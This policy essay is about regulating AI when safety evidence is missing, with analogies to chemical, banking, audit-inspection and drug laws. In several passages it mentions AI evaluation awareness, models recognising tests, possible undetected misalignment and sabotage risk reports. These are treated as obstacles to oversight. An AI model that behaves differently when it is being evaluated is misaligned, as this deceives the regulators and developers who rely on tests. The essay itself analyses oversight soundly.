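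Suppose a real, imperfect test catches 80% of hazardous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If a system with a 17% chance of being hazardous passes, that chance falls to about 4%, so the regulator can allow it. The test is still worth about $8.3 million. If the test instead catches only 20% of hazardous systems, a pass lowers the chance only to 15.4%, just above the threshold. The regulator would then restrict the system whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. Evaluation awareness could make a test for deception this weak, however much access the evaluator has.

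Testing also takes time, and the regulator must decide whether people may use the system in the meantime. For a closed model, the regulator can allow limited use and tighten the rules if the results are bad. Nobody can recall an open model's weights once the developer publishes them, so testing after release is too late to prevent the harm that restricting release would have prevented.

### Harsh defaults that draw out information

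A regulator may have good reason to assign an untested system the highest risk level even if it doesn't believe the risk is that high. In a 1989 article on contract law, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term that one party would not want, so that this party has a reason to speak up beforehand. They called such a term a penalty default. The usual approach was to supply the term most parties would have wanted.

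Their best-known example is the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*. A mill in Gloucester stopped when its crankshaft broke. The owners hired carriers to deliver the shaft as a pattern for a new one, and the carriers delivered it late. The owners sued for lost profits and failed, because the carriers had not known that a delay would keep the mill idle. Under this rule, a customer with an unusual amount at stake has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care and charge for it. If carriers automatically owed all lost profits, the customer could keep quiet and pay the ordinary price.

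The same reasoning applies when a developer knows more about its system than the regulator does. Suppose publishing its test results would cost a developer $1 million, and a restriction would cost it $8 million in sales. If the regulator restricts systems whose results are unpublished, a developer with good results is $7 million better off publishing them. A developer with bad results gains nothing by hiding them, since it faces the restriction anyway. But if the regulator sets the default risk level at 17% and restricts only systems above 50%, systems with unpublished results stay on the market and neither developer has a reason to publish. A default of 51% would work as well as one of 100%, because both trigger the restriction.

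A penalty default works only if the developer can escape it by supplying information. A company that could test its model in a month can do this, but not if its government forbids it to share the results or if no reliable test exists for the risk. In those cases the harsh default burdens the company without producing any information. Even when a developer can supply information, it may be poor, since the developer needs to publish only enough to satisfy the regulator. Legal scholars disagree about how common penalty defaults are, and Eric Posner argued in 2006 that contract law contains none. That dispute is mostly about how to explain old rules and does not affect the incentive.

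A regulator and a forecaster can reasonably use different defaults for the same system, because a number chosen as an incentive should not be used in a forecast. Bank regulators, for instance, set punishing capital weights for some holdings that a bank cannot document, without claiming that those holdings are worthless. If a forecaster used a regulator's 100% default in the example of 100 systems, she would report the upper bound, 64%, as the actual rate.

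### How safety indices score missing information

Organisations that grade AI companies differ in how they score missing evidence. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies one point for each item they disclose from a list of 100, which ranges from the energy used in training to evaluations of risk. Undisclosed items score zero. In the latest edition, published in December 2025, the average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. This method suits a measure of transparency, but a reader who treats a low score as a sign of danger is assuming something close to the worst about what the company did not disclose.

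Wan and colleagues make an exception for information that a company doesn't have. A developer that trains its model on rented computers may not know how much energy they used, but it still gets the point if it says so and names the company that does know. It also generally gets the point if a contract forbids disclosure and it is clear about the contract. This lets readers distinguish a developer that lacks information from one that is withholding it, which they usually can't do when a developer says nothing. However, a company could earn points by signing contracts that forbid disclosure.

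A zero may also mean only that nobody found the information. For six companies that sent no report, the researchers searched public documents and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found for 8. The final scores used both searches, but an index that relied on only one would have marked down some companies for information they had published.

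Some companies receive no score. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven sent reports, half as many as the year before. They scored six of the others from public information because of their importance, and left out the remaining ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Z.ai. Sending no report therefore left xAI tied for last place, while Microsoft faced no penalty for doing the same.

The Future of Life Institute uses expert judgement instead of a points rule. For its Summer 2026 index, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies and graded each in six areas. The published method sets no general rule for missing evidence and no fixed weights for the 37 indicators, so each expert decided how much a gap should count. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

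Not answering the institute's survey seems to have lowered companies' grades. The five companies that answered averaged 1.83 on a scale where a C is 2.0. The four that did not (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) averaged 0.58, and each scored below all five respondents. Worse companies may be less willing to answer surveys, but Alibaba's grades in separate areas show how much the available evidence matters. It received an F for risk assessment, which depends heavily on what companies say about their own testing, and a C- for current harms, where experts could also consult public benchmarks. The C- equalled Z.ai's grade and beat Meta's D-, although both companies had answered the survey.

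The institute also says that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A company can therefore gain more by exaggerating than by saying nothing, a weakness of any index that penalises silence without checking what companies say.

SaferAI is stricter about gaps when it rates companies' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave 0% for any criterion that a framework did not mention. The median overall score was 18%. They accept that this method may underrate a company with strong practices that it hasn't written down, but argue that the public should be able to read such commitments. Cohere came last with 8%. The ranking leaves out six companies that promised to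 publish a framework and never did, including Mistral and Z.ai, so they look better than Cohere, which published a weak one. The Future of Life Institute avoided this problem by grading Mistral anyway, and put it last.

### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Developers face the same choice when their own tests are inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. These included tighter security for the model's weights and filters for weapons-related requests. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. But the model's knowledge had improved so much that the company could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

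Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework, supported this decision. The version then in force allowed a model to keep the weaker ASL-2 protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. A model near a threshold therefore needed more protection even if nobody had shown that it had crossed it. Filters and better security are much less burdensome than a ban and could prevent a very large loss, so under the threshold rule even a small probability of that loss was enough to justify them.

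OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution and switched on the corresponding safeguards. In February 2026 it took the same approach to the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

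In all three cases, the harsh default led to extra safeguards rather than a ban, and the company released the model. The company itself decided whether its tests had ruled out the danger, so a developer with weaker tests or more confidence could have declared its model safe on similar results. Developers are also tempted to make safeguards less demanding as they become more likely to apply. Eight days before the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic changed its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor and may have had good reasons for it, but outsiders could not check whether the launch influenced the decision.

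By February 2026, "cannot rule out" had also become difficult to apply to models that could automate AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this capability, but said that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It decided to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic must therefore explain why the risk is acceptable instead of relying on a default assumption about capability.

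Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy around such explanations. Version 3.0 introduced regular Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and keeps these reports, along with provisions for outside review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, states its conclusions as degrees of likelihood. For example, it describes as "very unlikely" the possibility that the company's models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

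A graded likelihood is more useful for decisions than a pass or fail, because a regulator can compare it with a threshold. But the likelihood has to be a number, because "unlikely" could mean 4% to one reader and 20% to another, and they would then make opposite decisions at a threshold of 5% or 15%.

The new policy also leaves more to the company's discretion. The Future of Life Institute criticises version 3.0 for retreating from earlier commitments to pause, and says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges. It also objects that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that the danger thresholds in OpenAI's framework are not measurable. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*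 that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A voluntary pause can be as cautious as a required one, but outsiders can neither predict when a company will begin one nor hold the company to it.

### Halting development when assumptions are unsupported

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would remove much of this discretion. They propose that any regulation based on evaluations require a developer to list the assumptions behind its tests, justify each one and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the justifications are inadequate, development should stop, as it would if the tests had found an unacceptable danger.

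For an existing model, they name three main assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, that a model failing the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. Using tests of today's models to show that the next ones will be safe requires seven more assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

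Good evidence shows that the assumption about full abilities can fail badly. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the examples of a common software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Treating 5% as the model's limit would have understated its performance by a factor of 20.

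The main objection is that developers could not currently meet the standard. Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions cannot be justified today. They think adequate justification may be possible for misuse by people, if evaluators have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. They see no clear method for systems that act on their own in harmful ways. A rule that halts development until someone justifies these assumptions would therefore take effect immediately for every developer whose models might pose that risk. Developers could not escape it by revealing what they know, so it would be a moratorium rather than a penalty default, and its supporters would have to defend it as one.

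The standard is even harder to meet because it depends on many assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart want development of high-risk systems to continue only if the assumptions hold "with very high probability". If ten independent assumptions each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The true figure could be higher, since real assumptions are probably not independent. For example, evaluators who are good at eliciting a model's abilities are likely to be good at designing tasks too. But a developer that seems to have strong support for each assumption could still fall far short of the standard overall.

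An unsupported assumption is also weak evidence of how dangerous the system is. It means that a good test result cannot bring p below the threshold, but p might have been below it already. Suppose a halt would cost $1 trillion and a catastrophe $100 trillion. The halt is then worthwhile if it would prevent a catastrophe with more than a 1% chance of happening, and someone has to argue for that probability on other grounds. Barnett and Thiergart could reply that when a mistake might be irreversible, the developer should have to show that the risk is low. That is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about who should bear the uncertainty, which no evaluation can settle.

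A regulator could adopt the first half of the proposal without the second. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations are worth running even when their assumptions are unsupported, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe. The regulator could require developers to declare their assumptions, and could disregard any good result that depended on an assumption reviewers found unsupported. The system would then count as untested for that risk and receive the regulator's default risk level, with a halt only where the threshold rule justified one.

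## Laws that restrict a product when safety data are missing

Chemical and banking rules already penalise missing information without waiting for evidence of harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must restrict a new chemical if it has too little information to evaluate the chemical. In the European Union, a company may not sell most chemicals until it has filed safety data. If a bank cannot find out what an investment contains, international banking standards require it to hold enough capital to survive losing the entire investment. These rules work partly as penalty defaults, because a company can escape the restriction by supplying information. Their effectiveness depends heavily on who checks that information and how quickly.

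### New chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) covers most industrial chemicals in the US. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new one. Congress rewrote the next step in 2016, and the current text, in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires the EPA to make one of three findings:

| What the EPA finds | What follows |
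|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | The EPA must restrict it |
| The EPA has too little information for a "reasoned evaluation", or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk in the absence of that information, or companies will make it in large amounts with substantial exposure | The EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits it |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start production |

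A lack of information is therefore enough for an order, even if the EPA has seen no sign of harm. The EPA must restrict the chemical only as far as necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk, so the order need not be a ban. The company can make and sell the chemical under the order's conditions while it develops the missing data.

The EPA must therefore decide how much restriction is necessary for a risk it has just said it cannot evaluate. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how the EPA fills gaps in the data with predictive models, for instance of workers' exposure, and compares the new chemical with similar ones. One manufacturer complained that the EPA would not name the chemicals it had used for comparison, so the company could not challenge the result.

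The company must give the EPA the safety information it has or can reasonably obtain, but it does not have to prove that its chemical is safe and usually does not have to run new tests. It cannot start production until the EPA has made a finding. If the agency misses its deadline, which it may extend by up to 90 days, it usually has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

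Before 2016, missing data favoured the manufacturer. If the EPA took no action within the review period, the company could go ahead. The agency did not have to publish a finding on each new chemical. When information was insufficient, it could propose an order but did not have to, whereas now it "shall issue" one, according to the amendment notes that CounselStack reproduces. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* reports that, to require tests of chemicals already on the market, the EPA often had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk. That finding frequently required the very data the tests were meant to produce, so a company that ran no tests gave the EPA less to act on.

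Orders are now the usual outcome. By late June 2026, the EPA had found only 13 submissions that year "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). In every other review it completed, the agency found that the chemical or new use "may present" such a risk, which requires an order. The firm thinks the agency's findings are skewed in that direction. They may also reflect how little companies know about new chemicals when they submit them, since the EPA makes the "may present" finding when it lacks sufficient information.

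The reviews are also slow. The EPA completed 1,163 of them between 2017 and 2022, according to figures in the National Law Review. It finished less than 10% within the initial 90 days and took more than 180 days on at least 53%. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell counts 135 completed cases in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 165 the year before. Early in 2026 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counted 446 new chemicals under review, 307 of them for a year or more. At the 2025 rate, the EPA would need more than three years to finish all 446, even if no company submitted another.

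Congress had not fixed this by the middle of 2026. The EPA's authority to charge fees for reviews was due to expire on 30 September. Committees in both houses had drafted bills to renew it and change other parts of the law, but had not introduced them. The EPA amended its review rules in December 2024, which may reduce delays, but opponents were challenging those rules in court.

Delaying new products can harm safety as well as business. Of 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays and six said these gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. GAO did not check the companies' accounts, and its sample was too small to represent the industry. The concern is still reasonable. Because the 2016 trigger applies to new chemicals and significant new uses, a safer replacement can wait a year while the older product stays on sale.

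### "No data, no market" in the European Union

The EU adopted its chemicals regulation, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in 2006. Its Article 5 is headed "No data, no market" (*Registration of Substances*, 2020). A company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it. The registration file must contain safety data, and larger tonnages require more. Unlike a US manufacturer, the company must show how people can use the substance safely. But *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements* notes that REACH is not strictly a system of approval before sale.

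The company may start selling if ECHA raises no objection within three weeks. Under Article 20, which REACHOnline reproduces, the agency has that time to check that the file is complete, and this check "shall not include an assessment of the quality or the adequacy" of the data. Products that an overworked agency would hold up in the US can therefore go on sale in the EU.

German government scientists screened 1,814 files on substances made or imported in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015, *REACH Compliance*). They checked eight requirements, including data on damage to genes, harm to fertility and whether the substance breaks down in the environment. They found 58% of the files deficient, could not reach a firm conclusion on 42%, and found one that met every requirement.

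That last figure makes the data look worse than they are, because a file fails if it falls short on a single requirement, and most of the deficient files fell short on only one or two. The compliance rate for each requirement is more informative. By 2018, BfR, the German institute that ran the project, had analyzed the undecided cases more closely and put the average rate at 31% for these substances. If a file had an independent 31% chance of meeting each of eight requirements, fewer than one file in 10,000 would meet them all (0.31⁸ ≈ 0.00009). For substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, Germany's environment agency reported that on average 45% of the data for a requirement were compliant, 24% were not, and 31% remained undecided (Umweltbundesamt, 2020).

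Many of the undecided cases came from companies that had not run a standard test. REACH allows this if the company justifies it, for instance by using results from a similar substance. BfR found that companies did this for about 70% of the requirements it assessed, and that the alternative data or the justifications were often inadequate. In other files, the company had tested a material that did not match the substance it was registering. An official who checked only that the files were complete would have missed these problems.

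ECHA's own checks also often found data missing. In 2016 it made 183 checks and 168 requests for more data, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2018 it asked for more data in 211 of 286 cases, the Food Packaging Forum reported. Many of the 2018 checks were on substances that already worried the agency, so these rates probably overstate how often files lack data. Between 2021 and 2025, Britain, which has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU, checked 51 files for substances new to its system and needed more data for 11. But HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* also says most British files contained little data, because transitional rules gave companies more time to supply it.

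A little arithmetic shows why a company might file poor data. Suppose a proper study costs K, the agency checks a share q of files, and a company whose study is missing has to pay for it then, plus a fine F. Leaving out the study costs q × (K + F) on average, so including it is cheaper only if

F > K × (1 − q) / q

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of files. At that rate, if every check found the missing study, the fine would have to exceed €1.9 million to deter a company from omitting a €100,000 study. The EU raised the target to 20% in 2020, which lowers that figure to €400,000. If a company that fails a check only has to supply the study, it can expect to save money by waiting unless every file is checked.

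ECHA has since done much more checking. CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, a consultancy's summary, reports that the agency evaluated more than 10,000 files between 2021 and 2025 and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 more pieces of information. The summary also reports substantial non-compliance in many files and a backlog of follow-up work, so the share of deficient files may be higher than the roughly 12% that the number of decisions suggests. Imports are a particular weakness. Inspectors found that 32% of the imported mixtures they examined did not comply with the duty to register. In a 2026 document, the Council of the EU was still considering whether new laws or other measures should close the gap.

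*The "EU chemicals strategy for sustainability" questions regulatory toxicology* attributes the missing data to poor monitoring and enforcement, not to the requirements. The German results support this, because officials could identify the deficiencies only by comparing the files with clear requirements. But REACH also let companies sell chemicals before anyone had judged their data, so it relied mostly on later enforcement.

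### Bank holdings that nobody can see into

A bank's capital is the part of its funding, mostly shareholders' money, that can absorb losses without leaving depositors or other creditors unpaid. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international minimum standards for it, which countries adopt in their own laws. Each asset has a risk weight, and the basic minimum is

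capital = value of the asset × risk weight × 8%

An ordinary loan to a company with no credit rating has a risk weight of 100%, so a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the loan, or €80,000 for a €1 million loan. The highest weight is 1,250%. Since 1,250% × 8% = 100%, a bank must hold €1 million of capital against a €1 million holding with that weight, as if it expected to lose the full amount.

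A standard that the committee published in 2013 requires a bank to apply this weight to a stake in an investment fund if the bank can establish neither what the fund holds nor what it may hold. To use a lower weight, the bank must show that it qualifies. If it regularly receives information on the fund's assets that an independent party, such as a custodian bank, has verified, it can weight each asset as if it owned it directly. If it relies on someone else to calculate the weights, it must multiply the result by 1.2. If it knows only the fund's mandate, which limits what the manager may buy, it must assume that the manager has bought as much of the riskiest permitted assets as the mandate allows.

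Take a fund without debts that holds 20% in listed shares, with a risk weight of 250%, and 80% in bonds with a weight of 50%. Its mandate allows up to 40% in shares and the rest in bonds weighted at up to 100%:

| What the bank can establish | Calculation | Risk weight | Capital for €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's holdings | 20% × 250% + 80% × 50% | 90% | €72,000 |
| The holdings, with weights from a third party | 90% × 1.2 | 108% | €86,400 |
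| Only the mandate | 40% × 250% + 60% × 100% | 160% | €128,000 |
| Neither | Fixed weight | 1,250% | €1,000,000 |

Obtaining the mandate saves the bank €872,000 of capital, and obtaining verified data on the holdings saves only another €56,000. A fund manager who wants banks as customers therefore has a strong reason to give them at least a mandate with binding limits.

Banks must apply the same 1,250% weight to securitisations that they cannot adequately investigate. A securitisation bundles many loans, such as mortgages, and sells investors slices that bear losses in a set order. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks bought slices based on their credit ratings. The current standard requires a bank to understand the loans and the structure and to keep receiving data on late payments and similar matters. A bank that can't do this must use the 1,250% weight, whatever the slice's rating.

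Small gaps in the data have a smaller penalty. One of the standard's formulas starts from K, the capital that the loans in the pool would require. If the bank does not know whether a share u of the loans are in arrears, it calculates

K = (1 − u) × K₁ + u × 100%

where K₁ is the figure for the loans it does know about. If K₁ is 8% and u is 4%, K rises to 11.7%. This is like the upper bound on a hazard rate, in which every untested system counts as hazardous. Once u exceeds 5%, the bank can no longer use the formula and must apply the 1,250% weight to its whole slice.

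The 1,250% risk weight is usually far too high as an estimate of loss. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig studied US mortgage securities that private firms had issued up to 2008, which were among the assets most closely associated with the crisis. They found that top-rated securities, which made up most of the market, had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. But a small share of all the securities accounted for most of the losses, so a bank that could not investigate its holding might have owned one of the worst. The weight can even require more capital than the bank could lose. With the standard 2.5% buffer on top of the 8% minimum, a €1 million holding requires about €1.3 million in capital.

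It is harder to say how much information the banking rules have produced. A bank that cannot see what a fund holds can decline to invest, and nobody records how often this happens.

### What carries over to AI

Like these rules, an AI law could restrict a product without proof that it is dangerous. US chemical law suggests that such a restriction should be adjustable, because it may apply to almost everything. If an agency had to act whenever information was insufficient for a "reasoned evaluation", it would probably have to issue an order for every frontier model because of evaluation awareness. That would be tolerable if the orders required monitoring or limited some uses, but if they banned the models, the law would be a moratorium.

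Chemical regulators can also rely on standard tests. The German scientists could call a file deficient because recognised guidelines set out how to run each study. AI evaluators have similar tests for hacking, although models soon become too capable for them. Evaluators have no standard tests for deception, and some models can recognise when they are being tested, which a chemical cannot. For risks like deception, a developer could therefore meet a duty to file with a complete and honest report that still left the regulator unable to judge whether the system was safe.

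Delays are also a bigger problem for AI models than for chemicals. A chemical may stay on the market for decades, so a year's delay takes up only a small part of its commercial life, whereas Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 within about three months. A wait as long as the EPA's would outlast most models, and developers would experience it as a ban. Letting developers release after a quick check for completeness, as the EU does with chemicals, would avoid the wait but encourage developers to submit similarly poor files. Later enforcement would also be weaker for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published a month after the model's release, suggests that a well-staffed agency could review at least some risks fast enough.

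The banking standards avoid the queue because each bank calculates its own capital requirement and supervisors check it afterwards. But their graduated weights are based on long records of losses from loans, bonds and shares. No such record exists for severe harms from AI, so a regulator could rank kinds of evidence from better to worse but would have to guess how much each should reduce the burden. A bank also cannot lose more than it paid for a fund. An AI system could do far more damage than it is worth, much of it to people who never bought it, so setting aside its full price would not cover the damage.

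Fund mandates have no good equivalent for AI either. A mandate limits the risk a manager may take, even if the bank never sees the assets, but a capability test sets no upper limit on risk. Access restrictions are closer to a mandate, because a developer can limit some of the harm a model can do by allowing it to handle only certain tasks, provided the safeguards work.

Unlike the chemical laws, the capital rules penalise the customer, a bank, rather than the fund manager who holds the information. The manager discloses it to keep the bank's business. An AI regulator could likewise require hospitals, power companies or banks to take extra precautions when they use a model that outsiders cannot assess. This could put pressure on a foreign developer that the regulator has no power to inspect. It would not work for a model that a developer uses only in-house, because there are no customers to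 regulate.

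## Laws that penalise refusal of inspection

Some laws penalise a firm for keeping an inspector out, whereas chemical and banking rules penalise a gap in the data however it arose. A refusal is easier to prove than a danger, and a firm can often end it at will, so punishing it seems fair. But sometimes the firm is willing and its government forbids the inspection. US laws on share listings, medicines, exports and unfair trade handle this problem differently. Britain's long inspection of Huawei's telecoms equipment exposed another problem, because the company opened its code to inspectors and they still could not say that its products were safe.

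### The trading ban for companies with uninspected auditors

A company whose shares trade on a US exchange must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest auditors every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and interview the staff.

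For more than a decade China did not allow such inspections, yet Chinese companies stayed on US exchanges. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the PCAOB's complaint that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing audit papers before US inspectors could see them. The PCAOB had reached workable agreements with more than 20 other foreign authorities, some of which had similar legal requirements. According to *With audit deal, China delisting risk ebbs — for now* (Axios, 2022), Chinese companies cited a national security law against handing data to foreign governments.

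Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020 to stop foreign authorities from blocking inspections of auditors. Under the current text on govinfo, the law applies when the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) cannot "inspect or investigate completely" an auditor because of a position taken by a foreign authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must then identify every company that uses such an auditor. If a company is identified for two consecutive years, the SEC must ban trading in its shares, both on exchanges and over the counter. The company can end the ban by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected. If it later has one more year without inspection, the ban returns for at least five years.

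The PCAOB made its finding against mainland China and Hong Kong on 16 December 2021. The deadline was then three years, so no bans were imminent. By August 2022 the SEC had listed more than 270 Chinese companies as at risk of a ban. On 26 August the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB said it would consider its access complete only if it alone chose which firms and audits to inspect, its staff could see unredacted working papers and keep what they needed, and they could question anyone involved in the audits.

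The board then tested the agreement. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes more than 30 staff working in Hong Kong for nine weeks on eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. The staff deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They added another after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork, which would have exposed anyone who had prepared only the expected files. Chinese authorities handed over everything requested, and on 15 December the board withdrew its 2021 finding. Two weeks later Congress shortened the deadline from three years to two.

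Inspectors found serious problems in seven of the eight audits, all four at KPMG Huazhen and three of four at PwC Hong Kong. The PCAOB calls these rates unacceptable. A deficiency of this kind means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. It does not mean the company's accounts were false. The board chose the audits partly for their risk, so the results cannot be generalised to all Chinese audits. It also said early on that the number and type of problems were typical of first inspections elsewhere. Even so, investors had relied on these audits for years without anyone checking them. Access also led to penalties. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million after staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

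The access may no longer be complete. In July 2025 the chairs of two congressional committees, John Moolenaar and Rick Scott, wrote to the SEC that the agreement lets Beijing control access and withhold some categories of information (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025). Their letter cites no inspection in which this happened, and it contradicts the PCAOB's own account of 2022. Even so, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators in February 2026 that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) quotes him as calling this "one of the main issues" for the board.

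China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China in October, watching inspectors at work in Shanghai and meeting senior regulators in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) adds that this was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board since the agreement took effect, and that the US side restated that it would not lower its standards. The law lets the board reconsider its determination at any time, and the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* commits it to doing so at least once a year.

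### Did the threat open the files?

The PCAOB's chair said in 2022 that access to Chinese firms' audit papers was "only possible" because of the leverage the Act had created, in a statement carried by Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. The board has an interest in praising the law that gave it that leverage, but Shaswat Das, formerly its chief negotiator with China, also told The Wire China's *Trading Truce* (2022) that the deal could not have happened without the Act.

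The history supports this view more than the testimonials do, since one year with a deadline achieved more than a decade of negotiation without one. The two countries' 2013 cooperation agreement carried no threat of delisting and produced only patchy access. The 2022 agreement came eight months after the first formal finding, and China's securities regulator had begun to help with US document requests in April, before the agreement was signed.

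China also made the concession easier for itself. Two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies, including the oil company Sinopec and the insurer China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. *Chinese NYSE delistings could pave way for audit deal with U.S* (Murdoch, Wu and Xie, 2022) quotes a Hong Kong lawyer who thought Beijing was more worried about these companies' files than about those of private ones. An SEC official had suggested in May that China might withdraw the most sensitive companies so that the rest could comply. All thirteen state-controlled companies that were listed in the US when the Act passed have since left.

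On that reading, the threat of a ban led China to open some companies' audits to inspection and withdraw other companies from American exchanges. This is probably right, though it understates what Beijing gave up, because the PCAOB's inspectors still looked at audits of large state-owned companies that autumn. The departures also did not make a deal inevitable. Paul Gillis, a retired accounting professor at Peking University, agreed at the time that they gave China more room to compromise but still expected politics to get in the way. The threat was probably necessary for the agreement, and the exit of the most sensitive companies probably helped.

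Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024), in *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*, expect the law to harm US investors overall. If inspections continue, investors gain only modestly. If China goes back on the deal, which they consider quite likely at some point, the companies must delist. Investors may then have to accept other shares in exchange or see insiders take the company private.

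Their argument depends on how large these effects are and how likely China is to renege. Suppose inspections are worth 1% of an investor's holding, delisting would cost 20%, and q is the chance of delisting. The law benefits the investor only if

(1 − q) × 1% > q × 20%

which requires q to be below about 4.8%. These figures are only illustrative, and a delisting that cost 5% would raise the limit to about 17%. The calculation also leaves out any fraud that inspections deter. But it exposes a weakness in sanctions of this kind. Chinese officials decide whether inspectors get in, while the cost of a refusal falls on companies and on the investors whom the law is meant to protect.

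### Medicines from factories that keep inspectors out

Since 2012, US law has treated a drug as "adulterated" if the owner, operator or agent of the place where it was made or stored "delays, denies, or limits" an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in (21 U.S.C. 351(j)). The term normally describes a contaminated product, but under this rule it applies even if the drug is pure. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

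The label matters because selling an adulterated drug is illegal, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug at the border if it merely appears adulterated. Refusing an inspection was already an offence, but American prosecutors could do little about a factory manager in another country. The 2012 rule applies to the goods instead, which have to pass through US customs.

A single obstructed visit is enough to trigger the penalty, with no waiting period. The law counts delaying or limiting an inspection as well as denying one, which rules out the obvious ways of refusing without saying so. In a warning letter to Nippon Fine Chemical, a Japanese maker of drug ingredients, the FDA described employees standing shoulder to shoulder to keep an investigator out of part of a laboratory. Its guidance also covers less overt methods, such as leaving an investigator in a conference room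 for an unreasonable time without the requested documents.

Under the guidance, a delay is acceptable if the firm has a reasonable explanation. For example, a factory that makes a drug once a month may ask the FDA to come when the line is running, and an investigator may have to put on sterile clothing before entering a clean area. The rule also does not apply when the FDA itself fails to inspect. In March 2020 the agency postponed most of its foreign inspections because of Covid-19, and the medicines from those factories did not become adulterated as a result.

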